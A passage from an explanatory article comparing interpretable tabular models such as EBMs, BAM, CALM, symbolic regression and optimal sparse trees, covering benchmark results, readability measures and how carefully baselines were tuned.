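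The BAM has no separate curves, although a term becomes a curve if training picks the same input twice for it. Koike used 15 terms, trained each model from ten random starting points and kept the result with the lowest training error.

| Dataset | Linear or logistic | EBM without pairs | BAM | EBM with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California houses (RMSE) | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.589 | 0.462 |
| Bicycle hire (RMSE) | 141.9 | 99.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 |
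| Wine quality (RMSE) | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.721 | 0.667 |
| Titanic survival (AUC) | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| Census income (AUC) | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.929 |
| Diabetes (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.824 | 0.831 |

Koike describes the BAM's accuracy as comparable to that of standard GAMs. The BAM does clearly better than the GAM only on bicycle hire, where the effect of the hour depends on whether it is a working day. On the diabetes data, the BAM does no better than logistic regression, which is simpler than both.

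The EBM with pairs has up to 36 plots on the California data, so the BAM's 15 are a substantial reduction. But the comparison lacks an EBM restricted to 15 terms. On the bicycle data, such an EBM could have a curve for each of the 13 inputs and two heat maps. A heat map for hour and working day would probably remove much of the GAM's error.

A model made of simple shapes can also be hard to interpret as a whole. A hill contains main effects of both its inputs, and several hills can share an input, so a reader who wants to know how temperature affects the prediction may have to add up several plots. Koike leaves to future work whether the terms are unique and how concurvity affects them.

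### A study of 216 datasets

All the comparisons so far come from people with a model to promote. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), who proposed no new model in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 yes/no classification datasets from a public collection, after removing synthetic data. They count 16 methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four appear in both groups, so there are 12 different algorithms if linear and logistic regression are counted separately.

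For each dataset and method, they tried up to 50 combinations of settings and allowed at most 300 seconds for the final fit on one processor core. They measured the share of variance explained in regression and the F1 score in classification.

In regression, the EBM clearly had the best average rank. The next group was symbolic regression, a neural GAM called IGANN, and polynomial regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero. Ordinary linear models, decision trees and nearest neighbours came last. The EBM and symbolic regression did not differ significantly, however, in a test of the scores instead of the ranks.

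The methods had no such order in classification. The EBM was slightly ahead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, was clearly behind, but the others overlapped. Billa and colleagues tried to predict the methods' average performance on a dataset from its properties, such as its size and how linear it is. These properties explained 64 per cent of the variance in regression but only 28 per cent in classification, so somebody with a classification task has to try several methods.

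The EBMs that Billa and colleagues tested were barely GA2Ms, because the search only allowed values from 0 to 2 for the number of interactions. In InterpretML, that means at most two pairs if the values were whole numbers, whereas the default would include all 45 pairs on a regression table with ten inputs. The search also limited boosting to between 100 and 200 rounds, far below the default maximum of 50,000. Billa and colleagues deliberately kept models small so that people could read them, but they allowed polynomial regression to use products of two or three inputs. The EBM's lead in regression therefore probably understates what a GA2M can do.

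On small regression tables from the same collection, Jia and colleagues' EBM with four of TabDistill's interactions also ranked ahead of XGBoost.

Billa and colleagues also report an "interpretability tax", meaning that methods that search for sparse or smooth models take much longer to train. Optimal sparse trees took about a hundred times as long as ordinary trees, and IGANN was the slowest method apart from symbolic regression, which used its full 300 seconds by design. But the lasso, a linear model that is also sparse because it sets coefficients to zero, trained quickly. The extra training time therefore seems to come from searching through many possible structures, not from sparsity.

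### Short formulas and small trees

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that balances accuracy against length. For market B in the house-price example, it could find

price = 150,000 + 100,000r + 50,000d + 100,000rd

where r is 1 for a four-room house and d is 1 for the good district. One line replaces two curves and a heat map. A formula can also contain a product of three inputs, which no GA2M can represent on the same scale.

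Symbolic regression did particularly well on small datasets in Billa's study but did relatively worse as the number of rows grew. Tripling the time limit on ten of the largest datasets made almost no difference. The formulas stayed short even when there was enough data to support longer ones, so the researchers attribute the relative decline to the length penalty.

A short formula can still be hard to understand. In x₁ × exp(x₂) / (x₁ + x₃), the effect of x₁ depends on both other inputs, and most readers would have to plot it to see how.

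Optimal sparse trees address a different weakness. An ordinary decision tree picks its cuts one at a time and can end up larger than necessary. GOSDT, the program that Billa and colleagues used, searches for the tree with the lowest value of

share of training rows misclassified + λ × number of leaves

A leaf is an end point of the tree. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects the predictions for more than 1 per cent of the rows. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than ordinary ones and only slightly less accurate.

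Searching for the best tree rarely improves accuracy. In *Experiments with Optimal Model Trees* (2025), optimal trees were slightly ahead on only two of 25 classification datasets. One was a parity problem, where choosing cuts one at a time fails. Trees with a logistic regression in each leaf had the highest accuracy on ten. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), larger trees are generally more accurate than sparse ones, especially on complex tasks.

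Even so, a small tree can be the better choice. A person can memorise a tree with eight leaves and apply it without a computer by answering a few questions. An EBM with 20 inputs and default settings needs at least 80 scores for each prediction. Billa and colleagues call trees and formulas simulatable, because a person can take in the whole model and work out its output. They class EBMs as decomposable, meaning that people can study each part separately.

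An eight-leaf tree can give only eight different predictions. That may be enough to decide whom to admit to hospital but not to rank a thousand patients by risk. Which model is better depends not only on accuracy but also on whether people need to memorise the model, check each input's effect or rank cases as finely as possible.

### Measuring how readable a model is

The simplest measures count a model's parts, such as leaves, non-zero coefficients or heat maps, and work reasonably well within one family of models. *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025) cites a study in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, they preferred deep ones to shallow ones. Limiting depth, as many studies do to keep trees readable, is therefore a poor substitute for limiting the number of leaves.

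Counts are much less useful for comparing models from different families. Krishnamoorthy counts the fitted units that a reviewer would have to inspect and calls the total "audit load", but acknowledges that the units differ in how much they express. One unit may be a rule with two conditions, and another a single cell in an EBM's lookup table. By this measure, a 64 by 64 heat map counts as 4,096 units even if it shows one smooth slope that a reader grasps at a glance. Scoring models against a list of criteria has problems too. Billa and colleagues point out that decision trees scored low for interpretability on the criteria of Kruschel's team, which few people would expect.

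CALM's developers instead ask which questions a reader can answer from a single plot. In their bicycle model, moving from 8 am to 10 am on a working day always lowers the prediction by 353 rentals. In the EBM with pairs, the change depends on the other inputs and ranges from −430 to −257 in the middle 90 per cent of cases. The single number is easier to read, but some of the EBM's variation may be real, since the EBM predicts more accurately.

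They also tested 25 people on such questions. The participants answered only 54 per cent correctly with the CALM's curves and 34 per cent with the EBM-style curve and heat maps. Every question was about the effect of the hour, which the CALM shows in one plot and the GA2M spreads over several. The researchers also did not vary the order of the two models, so practice could explain some of the difference.

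The case for GAMI-Net and the BAM is based on how their plots look, without any tests on readers. *GAMI-Net* treats the jumps in EBM curves as a defect, but some jumps, such as the drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332, are real features of the data.

### Is the GA2M tuned as carefully as its rivals?

The papers that introduce these models treat the GA2M baseline in different ways:

| New model | Settings of the new model | Settings of the EBM with pairs |
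|---|---|---|
| GAMI-Net | Mostly fixed, up to 20 pairs | Default, 20 pairs |
| NODE-GA2M | Random search over about ten settings | Best of 16, 32, 64 or 128 pairs on medium datasets, 64 on large ones |
| CALM | Fixed | Default, 0.9 pairs per input |
| BAM | Fixed, best of ten starts | Default, up to 5 pairs per input |

Only NODE-GA2M had a clear advantage in tuning, and only on the large datasets where it won. The CALM and BAM papers tuned neither their own models nor the GA2M, which is fair but doesn't show how well a tuned GA2M would perform. Some other studies, including Gerber and Lloyd's test of their own smooth models, removed the pairwise interactions. Billa and colleagues report that the paper that introduced IGANN also set the EBM's interactions to zero, and they believe this is why IGANN beat the EBM there but not in their own study.

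The number of pairs can matter more than the choice of model. On the bicycle data, the EBM had an RMSE of 54.8 when CALM's developers allowed it 10 pairs and 49.4 when Koike allowed it up to 65. The second figure is 10 per cent lower, a difference nearly three times NODE-GA2M's average advantage on the large datasets. Koike's version of the data has two more inputs, which may account for some of the difference.
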